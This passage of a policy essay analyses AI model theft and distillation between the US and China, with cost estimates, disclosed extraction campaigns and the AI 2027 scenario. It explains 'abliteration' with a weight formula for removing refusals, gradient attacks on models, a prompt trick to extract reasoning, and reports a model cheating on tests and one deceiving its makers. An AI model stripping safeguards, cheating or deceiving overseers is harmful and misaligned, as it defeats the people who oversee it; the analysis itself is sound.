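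Excluding people by nationality would be quicker but far less precise. Suppose that the spies in the same invented laboratory, between two and three on average, were all among its 1,000 employees born in China. A ban on Chinese-born staff would remove 399 innocent people for every spy. It would also encourage Beijing to recruit people of other nationalities, whom the laboratory might watch less closely.

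The Manhattan Project would have gained little from such a ban. Hall was born in New York, as was David Greenglass, a machinist who also spied at Los Alamos. Fuchs was born in Germany, but so was Hans Bethe, who ran the laboratory's theoretical division. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, came from Italy. A rule strict enough to keep out Fuchs would also have kept out some of the project's best scientists.

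Suspicion can also drive talent to the rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The United States held him for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles. In 2018 the Justice Department started the "China Initiative" to combat economic espionage. It charged several academics whose cases then collapsed, including the engineer Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and ended the programme in 2022 after complaints that it cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent.

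Monitoring what people do is fairer than judging them by where they come from, and it would have had a better chance of stopping Ding. After Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency files in 2013, the agency began to treat every employee as a possible risk. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, described a system in which sensitive decisions need two people's approval and software checks for abnormal activity. A laboratory can apply these measures to all its staff, wherever they come from, but some researchers will resent the close monitoring enough to leave.

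### American plans to steal from China

CNAS has also recommended that the United States prepare to steal AGI technology in case China gets it first. In the same list of recommendations, it called for diplomatic channels with China on AI.

The advice is conditional and easy to defend from Washington's point of view. If American AI fell to second place, learning how the leading system worked could prevent a dangerous imbalance. But the argument applies equally to China, which is behind now. An American who accepts it can object that Chinese theft harms the United States, but can't call it strange for a lagging state to steal.

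The condition may also make little difference in practice, because a service that started looking for agents only after China had built AGI would probably be too late. Fuchs had already worked for Soviet intelligence for three years when he reached Los Alamos. According to Senator Mark Warner, American spies had few sources inside Chinese technology companies in 2025, so preparing would mean recruiting people there in advance. If Chinese counterintelligence officers caught one of these recruits, they would have little reason to believe that Washington had only been preparing.

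## Copying a model by training on its answers

If a laboratory sells access to its model, a rival can distil it by training another model on its answers, even if the laboratory has vetted its staff and secured its weights. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

### From probabilities to text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the original form of this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted a small model, which needs less computing power, to do what a large one could, mainly in recognising images and speech.

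Suppose that a large model looks at a photograph of a lorry and gives a probability of 90 per cent to "lorry", 9 per cent to "bus" and 1 per cent to "horse". An ordinary label would say only "lorry", but these figures also show that lorries look more like buses than like horses. If p_i is the teacher's probability for option i and q_i is the student's, training tries to reduce the loss

L = −Σ p_i log q_i,

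which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and his colleagues also softened both sets of probabilities. A model first computes a raw score z_i for each option, and

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where T is called the temperature. Raising T from 1 to 2 turns 90, 9 and 1 per cent into about 70, 22 and 7, so the student learns more from the unlikely options.

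In a language model, the options are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. An outsider usually sees only the tokens that the teacher chose, not the probabilities of the others. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y_1 to y_n, the loss is then

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

Training on this loss makes the student more likely to produce each token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. At a temperature of 1, the two losses are equal on average if the outsider collects many unfiltered answers. An outsider can therefore learn the same things as the owner but needs far more answers. The outsider would need about a hundred answers to notice that the teacher produces "bus" roughly nine times in a hundred, while the owner can read that probability directly.

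To distil a model from outside, engineers choose an ability they want and write prompts that exercise it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain all its reasoning. One such request is harmless, but Anthropic says it has seen similar prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The engineers store the answers and discard the bad ones, such as code that fails its tests or incorrect sums. They then train the student model on the rest, usually after it has learned the basics from ordinary text.

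The teacher can also grade answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to grade answers against a marking scheme. DeepSeek could then use the grades to reward its own model during training. A student trained this way writes its own answers, so it isn't limited to imitating the teacher's.

### What reasoning traces add

A trace is the working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer. A student model trained only on the answer to a hard problem, such as "17", has almost nothing to imitate. The trace also shows how to split up the problem, try an approach and go back after a mistake.

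DeepSeek measured the benefit in its 2025 paper on R1. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, most of them with reasoning, and trained smaller models on them. One of these, based on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 72.6 per cent on an American mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's examples.

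Developers therefore have good reason to hide their models' reasoning traces, and rivals to look for ways to obtain them. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a more direct method. Alibaba allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request so that Claude would reveal its reasoning before answering.

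The student improves most at tasks that the prompts cover thoroughly and whose answers are easy to check, such as programming. It gains less knowledge of obscure facts, because no practical set of answers covers everything the teacher knows. Style is the easiest to copy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had improved little or not at all on tasks that were rare in the training examples.

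A distilled model can look closer to the frontier than it is. Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also thought the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities.

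### Why distillation is not the same as theft

Unlike a thief with stolen weights, a distiller still needs a base model, chips and engineers, and ends up with its own model, which has only some of the teacher's abilities. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs the Georgetown research centre CSET, stressed in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that nobody can steal a whole model this way.

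A rival that trains on a model's answers breaks the developer's terms of use, which forbid customers to use the answers to train competing models. The rival doesn't take any files, and it usually pays for the answers. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory has to evade that ban before it can query the model. Toner describes this copying as a breach of contract, but adds that recreating a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets improperly.

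Lawful distillation is common. Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster Flash versions, and academics distil commercial models for research, which companies mostly tolerate. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation in developing its open model Olmo 3, according to CNAS (2026). CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. The definition excludes an American company that uses fake accounts to copy Claude for itself. It is therefore reasonable for national security policy but doesn't help decide what is fair between competitors.

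Outsiders can't distil a covert project's models without access to their answers, but the project's engineers can still distil the other side's public models. The risk therefore falls on companies that sell access, and only on the models they have released.

Open-weight models are even easier to distil, because anyone can run them privately and read the full probabilities. An American laboratory could distil one of Moonshot's open models without Moonshot knowing. The public record of who distils whom is therefore skewed towards closed models, because only their owners can see it happening.

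### What the companies have disclosed

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of one request and its answer. OpenAI had complained to American lawmakers that month about Chinese "efforts to free-ride" on its work, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026). Lawfare noted that Google had reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

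Anthropic published much larger numbers in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The table compares the February figures with Infobae's report of the September ones.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, but for running a proxy service |
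| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

In June, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with its models through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). That count overlaps with the later one, so the two can't be added together.

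Copying on this scale is cheap. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens of answer each (an invented figure), they totalled about 300 billion tokens. At $25 per million, roughly what Anthropic has charged for text from its Opus models, they would cost about $7.5 million. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their models' work and used some of the conversations for training. If this is true, the two Chinese companies gave their customers' secrets to an American company while trying to copy its model. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a request from someone who, in Anthropic's view, probably belonged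 to the Chinese military. The user asked whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally.

Outsiders can't check any of these numbers, because only Anthropic has the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter controls on selling chips to China. However, its evidence goes beyond heavy use. It says it matched internet addresses and account details, traced some DeepSeek accounts to named researchers, and in some cases heard from other companies that had seen the same users. It also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours. This is weaker evidence, since many honest customers also switch to a new model immediately.

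### The American advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

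The agencies wrote that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness does not mean that Beijing ordered or paid for it, and the advisory gives no evidence even of awareness. The agencies may have secret evidence.

They also inferred from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. But a large campaign shows that a company valued the answers, not how much of its model came from them. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion tokens of distilled text would be less than 1 per cent of the total. A small share can still matter a great deal if it comes late in training and teaches reasoning, but they don't try to show in the advisory that it did.

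The dates in the DeepSeek entry are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out later. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the campaign had supposedly ended.

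The agencies may have been including updates, since DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of both models during 2025. That would explain most of the list, but not how DeepSeek could have distilled GPT-5 before it existed, so either the end date or the list is wrong. The list also omits OpenAI's first reasoning model, whose performance R1 roughly matched. The advisory therefore gives little support to the idea that distillation produced the R1 that surprised Washington in January 2025, though it may be right about later versions.

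The advisory also lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models MiniMax used to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. Again, a later version of M2 could explain this.

The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation in June 2026, and K3 was third on one world ranking in July. Moonshot therefore probably had less than two months to use the data, which is enough for the last stages of training but hardly for the core of a model. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. That case may have involved Z.ai, which Infobae says tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities and gave up. If so, Anthropic either missed the Moonshot campaign or left it out.

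China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusation baseless and said distillation was a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, who credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

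The Commerce Ministry's reply, as summarised, defends distillation in general but doesn't address the fake accounts. Its double-standard argument is only partly convincing, because the developers of many Chinese open-weight models permit distillation, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from distilling theirs. But the American companies are in an awkward position when they complain about copying. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

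*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment. The three that Anthropic accused in February had also said nothing publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. But DeepSeek had answered an older version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which may have included text written by such models.

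### How much of China's progress it explains

The strongest claims about distillation come from American companies and officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic said Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation.

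80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models. It says this is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. It also reports that, judging by compute alone, China should be about 13 months behind, but the gap is about six and a half months.

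These numbers are consistent. The United States has about 16 times China's compute, or four doublings, and quadrupling China's chips would remove two of them. But if distillation closes half of a 13-month gap, it accounts for the whole difference between the expected lag and the actual one. Good researchers and efficient engineering would then explain none of that difference, unless other disadvantages offset them. Some of what compute can't explain may have causes other than copying.

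Kyle Chan told the House committee that distillation does "not fully explain" Chinese progress and can improve a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to original engineering that American researchers recognise:

- Chinese developers rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a very large network for each token.
- DeepSeek invented a cheaper form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to earlier ones, and Z.ai and others adopted it.
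- Moonshot built its own design for handling up to a million tokens at once.
- Alibaba and Moonshot store their models' weights in less precise numbers, which makes the models cheaper to run.

A company can't copy any of these by imitating Claude's answers, because the answers don't reveal how Claude works inside. But Claude may have helped with this kind of work. Infobae reports that Alibaba also used it to develop training infrastructure and research new model designs. This is engineering help rather than distillation, and counts of exchanges don't separate the two.

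DeepSeek's published experiments provide better evidence. It trained one version of R1 by trial and error, with no worked examples of reasoning, and that version's score on the same mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70. That makes it hard to believe that R1's reasoning came mainly from an American model. However, DeepSeek used some worked examples to train the version it released as R1, so this result doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from an American model.

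*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a technical blog post, argues that distillation gives a model a fast start in reasoning but isn't the main cause of Chinese progress, and that cutting off access would not slow that progress much. The investment firm Sequoia Capital thinks distillation shortens the expensive last step from a strong base model to one near the frontier (*America’s Open-Model Paradox*). Toner thinks distillation probably isn't the main reason Chinese companies can follow American ones so quickly.

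Together these accounts suggest that distillation saves Chinese companies time and money late in training, but doesn't give them their base models or their most efficient designs. Anthropic's figures for 2026 are much larger, so distillation probably matters more now than when R1 appeared. Still, the advisory's word "core" goes further than any published evidence. Cutting off access would test the claim better. If American companies managed that and the Chinese lag then grew from about seven months towards 13, the advisory's claim would look much stronger, provided that China's supply of chips had not changed much.

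### Countermeasures and ordinary users

Companies can look for suspicious patterns, check who their customers are, reveal less in each answer and warn one another, but all of these measures also affect honest users.

When distillers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag far more honest customers than distillers. Suppose a company has a million accounts and one in a thousand is distilling. A detector that catches 90 per cent of distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 distillers and almost 10,000 honest customers. The advisory's warning signs include new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows, but an enthusiastic start-up might do the same.

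The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without being told and might use faulty code or a bad analysis, whereas a customer who is wrongly blocked knows it and can complain. The agencies also say that distillers already check the quality of the answers they collect to spot such defences, so altered answers might fool honest users more reliably than distillers.

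Anthropic now shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning by default, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. This makes the answers less useful to a rival, but it also makes it harder for a programmer or scientist to see where the model went wrong. Anthropic may also ask accounts from restricted countries, including China, Russia and Iran, to verify their identity, which would also burden honest users there.

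Banning accounts has limited effect because resellers can quickly replace them. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. It also accuses the Chinese company SenseTime of buying transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors. Buying transcripts would let a company train on Claude's answers without sending it any requests.

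OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. Anthropic wants Congress to make this easier, because it thinks antitrust law limits how much competitors can tell each other. Toner supports sharing and monitoring, which also help against other misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks. However, Toner warns that a narrow campaign against distillation could make American products less competitive or divert resources from protecting weights and secrets.

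## What a stolen model is worth and how it spreads further

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model, use it to build a successor, search it for weaknesses that the owner's copy shares, and strip out its safeguards. The owner's model still works, and the thief gains no chips. Depending on the use, the thief may need a single rack of servers or a national stock of chips.

| Gain | Chips needed | When the gain runs out |
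|---|---|---|
| Running the model | A dozen or so for one copy, hundreds of thousands for a large workforce of copies | When the thief can get a better model legally |
| Building a successor | Few for light retraining, tens of thousands for a new frontier model | When the thief's own models catch up |
| Finding the owner's weaknesses | Few | When the owner replaces the model |
| Removing safeguards | Few | Never, for that copy |

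A thief can build a successor by training the stolen model further on the thief's own data, or by distilling it, which means training another model on its outputs. When distilling a stolen model, the thief can see the full output probabilities, and the owner can't cut off access by closing the thief's accounts.

The weights also help a thief attack the owner's copy. Anyone who has them can calculate how each small change to a prompt alters the answer, and use this to search systematically for text that makes the model misbehave. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used this method on open models to find strings of odd characters that also worked, with varying success, on closed models whose weights they had never seen. A thief's attacks would be more likely to work, because the thief would develop them on the same model the owner runs. If the owner's government used that model to guard networks,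 the thief could prepare inputs that fool it and test them in private.

A company's filters and account bans operate on its own servers, so a thief leaves them behind. The refusals that training has built into the model come with the weights, but they are easy to remove. One method, known as "abliteration", compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it accepts. The average difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction r. An engineer then replaces each relevant table of weights W with

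W − r rᵀ W,

after which those weights can no longer produce activity along r, and the model mostly stops refusing. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in its tests of a Chinese open-weight model that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. A thief always runs the model itself.

### Why costly answers make weights less valuable

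Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that stolen weights could lose much of their value. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, was writing about reasoning models, which do better when they use more compute on each question. He gives a rule of thumb for trading this compute against training compute, counting both in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

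By this rule, using 100 times as much compute per answer improves a model about as much as using 25 times as much compute for training (10 to the power 1.4). A thief avoids the cost of training the model but still has to pay to run it. If developers stopped increasing training and spent 100 times as much on each answer instead, the thief would save no more than before and would pay far more to run the model. The saving would also shrink over time, because the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls about fourfold a year, by Ord's estimate. If stealing a model today would save $100 million, stealing the same model a year from now would save about $25 million.

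The argument depends on developers using most of their extra compute to generate answers rather than to train models. Ord wrote when reports suggested that larger training runs were no longer producing worthwhile gains, but Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that more compute for initial training was still improving models.

Ord also considers that developers might train the next model on answers that took a lot of computation to produce. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero was trained this way. A network suggested moves, a search that called the network thousands of times found better ones, and further training taught the network to suggest those better moves immediately. Repeating the cycle put the results of an enormous amount of searching into the weights. Theft of weights made like this would be more valuable because the thief would get those results without having to run the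 search.

Even when answers are expensive, some uses need few of them. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which a small Chinese model combined two known software flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The model worked for eight hours at a cost of $20.40, and a person spent 20 minutes on it. At the same rates, a thousand such attacks would cost about $20,000 and take one person eight weeks. If each answer cost a hundred times as much, the total would be about $2 million, which a state could easily pay. These estimates assume favourable conditions, since the model began with public information about both flaws and other targets could be much harder.

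A few copies of a stolen model can also be valuable in research. If the model is good at predicting which experiments will fail, it could save a laboratory from wasting months on a large training run. The laboratory wouldn't need to run many copies for this, because the benefit depends on the quality of the predictions.

### The same model with a sixteenth of the chips

80,000 Hours reports that the United States has sixteen times as much compute as China, but that figure is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's figures, the five largest American owners alone have about eight times as much as China, including China's smuggled chips.

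If American chips could run 1.6 million copies of a model at once, Chinese chips could run 100,000 copies of it. A hacking operation that needed 1,000 copies would use 1 per cent of China's capacity and less than 0.1 per cent of America's, so both countries could carry it out. But if serving a million office workers took 100,000 copies, China could serve one million workers and the United States 16 million.

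A state can improve these odds by pooling its chips. If China put all its chips into one project and the leading American project had a tenth of the American total, the ratio would be only 1.6 to 1. But China's companies would have no chips left to serve their own customers, so Beijing could hardly do this for long. An American agency that stole a Chinese model could run far more copies than its developers could. The United States would therefore get more out of a stolen model, but it has less reason to steal one as long as it leads.

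The calculation changes if the model can do AI research, because the copies then help build their successors. In the example below, China starts seven months behind. Human researchers on both sides advance at the same pace, which fits the roughly steady gap since 2023. Automated research raises the leader to eight times the human pace. The example assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the number of copies, because many of them duplicate each other's work, so the thief, with a sixteenth of the copies, reaches only twice the human pace. All these speeds are invented. The table gives the gap six months after the theft, in months of progress at the human pace.

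| Who does the research | Gap without theft | Gap after theft |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 0 |
| AI | 49 | 36 |

Theft saves the rival 7 months of ordinary progress in the first row and 13 in the second, so the stolen model is worth more when it can do research. But in the second row the thief also ends up three years behind, despite starting level. The result depends heavily on how much chips matter. If research speed rose in direct proportion to chips, the thief's copies would add only half as much as its human researchers already contribute. If a few brilliant copies could do nearly all the useful thinking, the thief would stay close, but this is less likely because AI experiments need chips too.

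### How quickly a theft loses its value

A stolen model gives its thief an exclusive advantage only until others can get something as good, which in cyber operations takes months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026) similarly found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026 in cyber abilities and one from December 2025 in overall abilities.

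A state that stole a closed model on its release day would therefore have perhaps half a year before anyone could download an equivalent. If breaking in took three months, at least half of that time could be gone. An unreleased model would keep its value for longer, which is a reason to target the laboratory's internal systems.

The open models replace each other even faster. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 in cyber tests by July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August.

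Half a year with a stolen model can still be enough to do lasting damage. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A thief who stole Mythos that month could have looked for the same flaws before anyone repaired them. By autumn the theft would have been worth much less, because defenders had been repairing flaws and a comparable model was available to download.

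### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, contains the best-known fictional theft of model weights. Chinese spies believe they may be able to steal from the leading American company, OpenBrain, only once, so China's leaders have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one. They wait, and in February 2027 they take Agent-2, an unreleased model that has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's research into better methods.

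An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's traffic detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the company at the centre of China's programme, but they do little damage because China has moved many of its chips to a well-guarded, isolated site. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan, while DeepCent's engineers work to get Agent-2 running efficiently. By the following month OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-3.

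By autumn DeepCent is two months behind. Evidence then emerges that OpenBrain's newest model is deceiving its makers, and the short lead becomes the main argument against stopping to investigate. In one ending the Americans carry on and AI eventually kills everyone, while in the other they slow down and keep control.

The theft itself is the most plausible part of this story, given the security ratings that Daily Sabah reported for OpenAI and Anthropic. The consequences depend on less certain assumptions:

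- **The model can speed up research.** If Agent-2 were only a good chatbot, DeepCent would save some training costs and gain some useful products, but its research would not accelerate.
- **Running it is affordable.** Ord points out that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. DeepCent would then gain little by running thousands of copies.
- **China has enough chips.** The scenario gives China about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. Even if the United States had all the rest, its advantage would be about sevenfold, not sixteenfold.
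- **DeepCent's own researchers are good.** Agent-2 is out of date within weeks, so the stolen file can't by itself explain why China is still close in the autumn.

The scenario's two-month gap is also larger than it sounds, because when research runs at eight times the ordinary pace, a rival two months behind lacks about 16 months of ordinary progress. American officials who thought only about the calendar could see an emergency when they actually had time to spend on safety. But DeepCent was only about six months behind before the theft, so the officials might have felt much the same pressure without it.

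### From one thief to many

Once a state steals a model, the model can also leak from that state's servers and staff. If each holder has an independent 10 per cent chance of leaking the model in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 19 per cent with two holders and 41 per cent with five. Later holders are also likely to have worse security than the first.

The NSA's lost hacking tools show how stolen software can spread. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published one of them, EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. North Korean hackers used it the next month in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Russian military hackers used it in June in the NotPetya attack, which caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

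The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had been using related NSA tools since at least March 2016, a year before they were published. Symantec thought the group had probably captured them during an American attack. Using a stolen model reveals less, because a state that attacks a network with software written by the model exposes the software but can keep the weights on its own computers.

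A thief might also sell the model. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build up Pakistan's nuclear programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya spent years trying to build an enrichment plant but never got one working, because it still had to make and assemble thousands of precise parts. Someone who bought a model's weights would need only suitable chips and a few competent engineers to run it.

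A state close to the frontier has good reasons not to sell a stolen model, since a sale would arm others and might reveal the theft. A state with few chips gets less from using the model and might prefer to trade it for money or a favour. Publishing the model would make sense mainly for a state that wanted to ruin the owner's business or deny the owner an advantage, and didn't mind its enemies having the model too.

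### GLM-5.3 and what publication does

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how advanced hacking abilities can spread without theft. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company first limited access to selected security partners and later published the model's weights. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

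*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests of the model. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but all of them failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

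Anthropic has an obvious interest here. It sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, and had kept Mythos from the public because of the same danger it now found in a rival's product. But its account of the safeguards is compatible with Z.ai's. Z.ai said it had added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring happen on the servers of whoever runs the model, so people who download the weights can leave them out. Anthropic's researchers also weakened the model's trained refusals by making an abliterated version, which still did most ordinary tasks.

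Independent tests support the claim that the model is capable. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days before Anthropic's report appeared. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular, a security company that also tests models for American laboratories, saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, Irregular also found that it broke instructions, so it might not do exactly what a hacker asked.

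How close GLM-5.3 is to the frontier depends on which closed model it is compared with. On ExploitBench, a set of real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Anthropic counted 50 complete attacks by GLM-5.3 in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about open weights may be exaggerated, and cites a joint American and British test from July. In that test, Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20.

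If Anthropic's 410 attempts were ten tries at the same 41 tasks, and Anthropic counted the same outcome, GLM-5.3 succeeded on about five tasks per round. It had therefore passed a threshold that Kimi K3 hadn't reached a few weeks earlier, and roughly matched the Mythos model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April. But it still scored about a quarter as high as the best closed models.

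Publishing a model gives far more people access to it than theft does, but it also alerts everyone. Testers can measure the model, defenders can use it to look for flaws, and governments know what their enemies have. After a secret theft, a single state has the model and nobody else prepares. Publication is probably worse if many criminals could use the model, but a secret theft could be worse if the main danger is a surprise attack by a well-equipped state.

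### A discovery that threatens encryption

Some of a model's outputs may be more dangerous to lose than the model itself. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned about threats to encryption, after leading AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses they had found in systems now in use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an American official declined to name the companies and that the significance of their findings is unclear. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published a separate, highly theoretical result about the newer "post-quantum" methods, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers and which the NSA wants everyone to adopt.

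CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves could steal such discoveries from the laboratories. A way to break a code might fill a few pages, and a thief who copies them doesn't have to repeat the thousands of expensive attempts a model may have needed to find it. Ord's argument therefore works in reverse for finished results, since a thief saves more by stealing a discovery that took more compute.

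If only one state knew how to break a common form of encryption, it would probably use the knowledge sparingly, because its targets would change their encryption if they noticed. It could read diplomatic and military messages for years. If criminals had the method too, they could attack banks, hospitals and private messages at once. That would do more immediate harm, although everyone would know they had to upgrade.

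Upgrading takes time, and the cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for whether it will come soon enough to protect messages that spies store now. If data must stay secret for x years, an upgrade takes y years and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in z years, the owner is in trouble when

x + y > z.

Suppose a foreign ministry's messages must stay secret for 10 years, and it needs four years to replace its encryption. It is safe if nobody can break its current encryption for another 20 years. But if a stolen discovery lets one rival break it in three years, that rival can read messages sent today seven years too early, and the ministry will keep sending messages the rival can read for another year after that.

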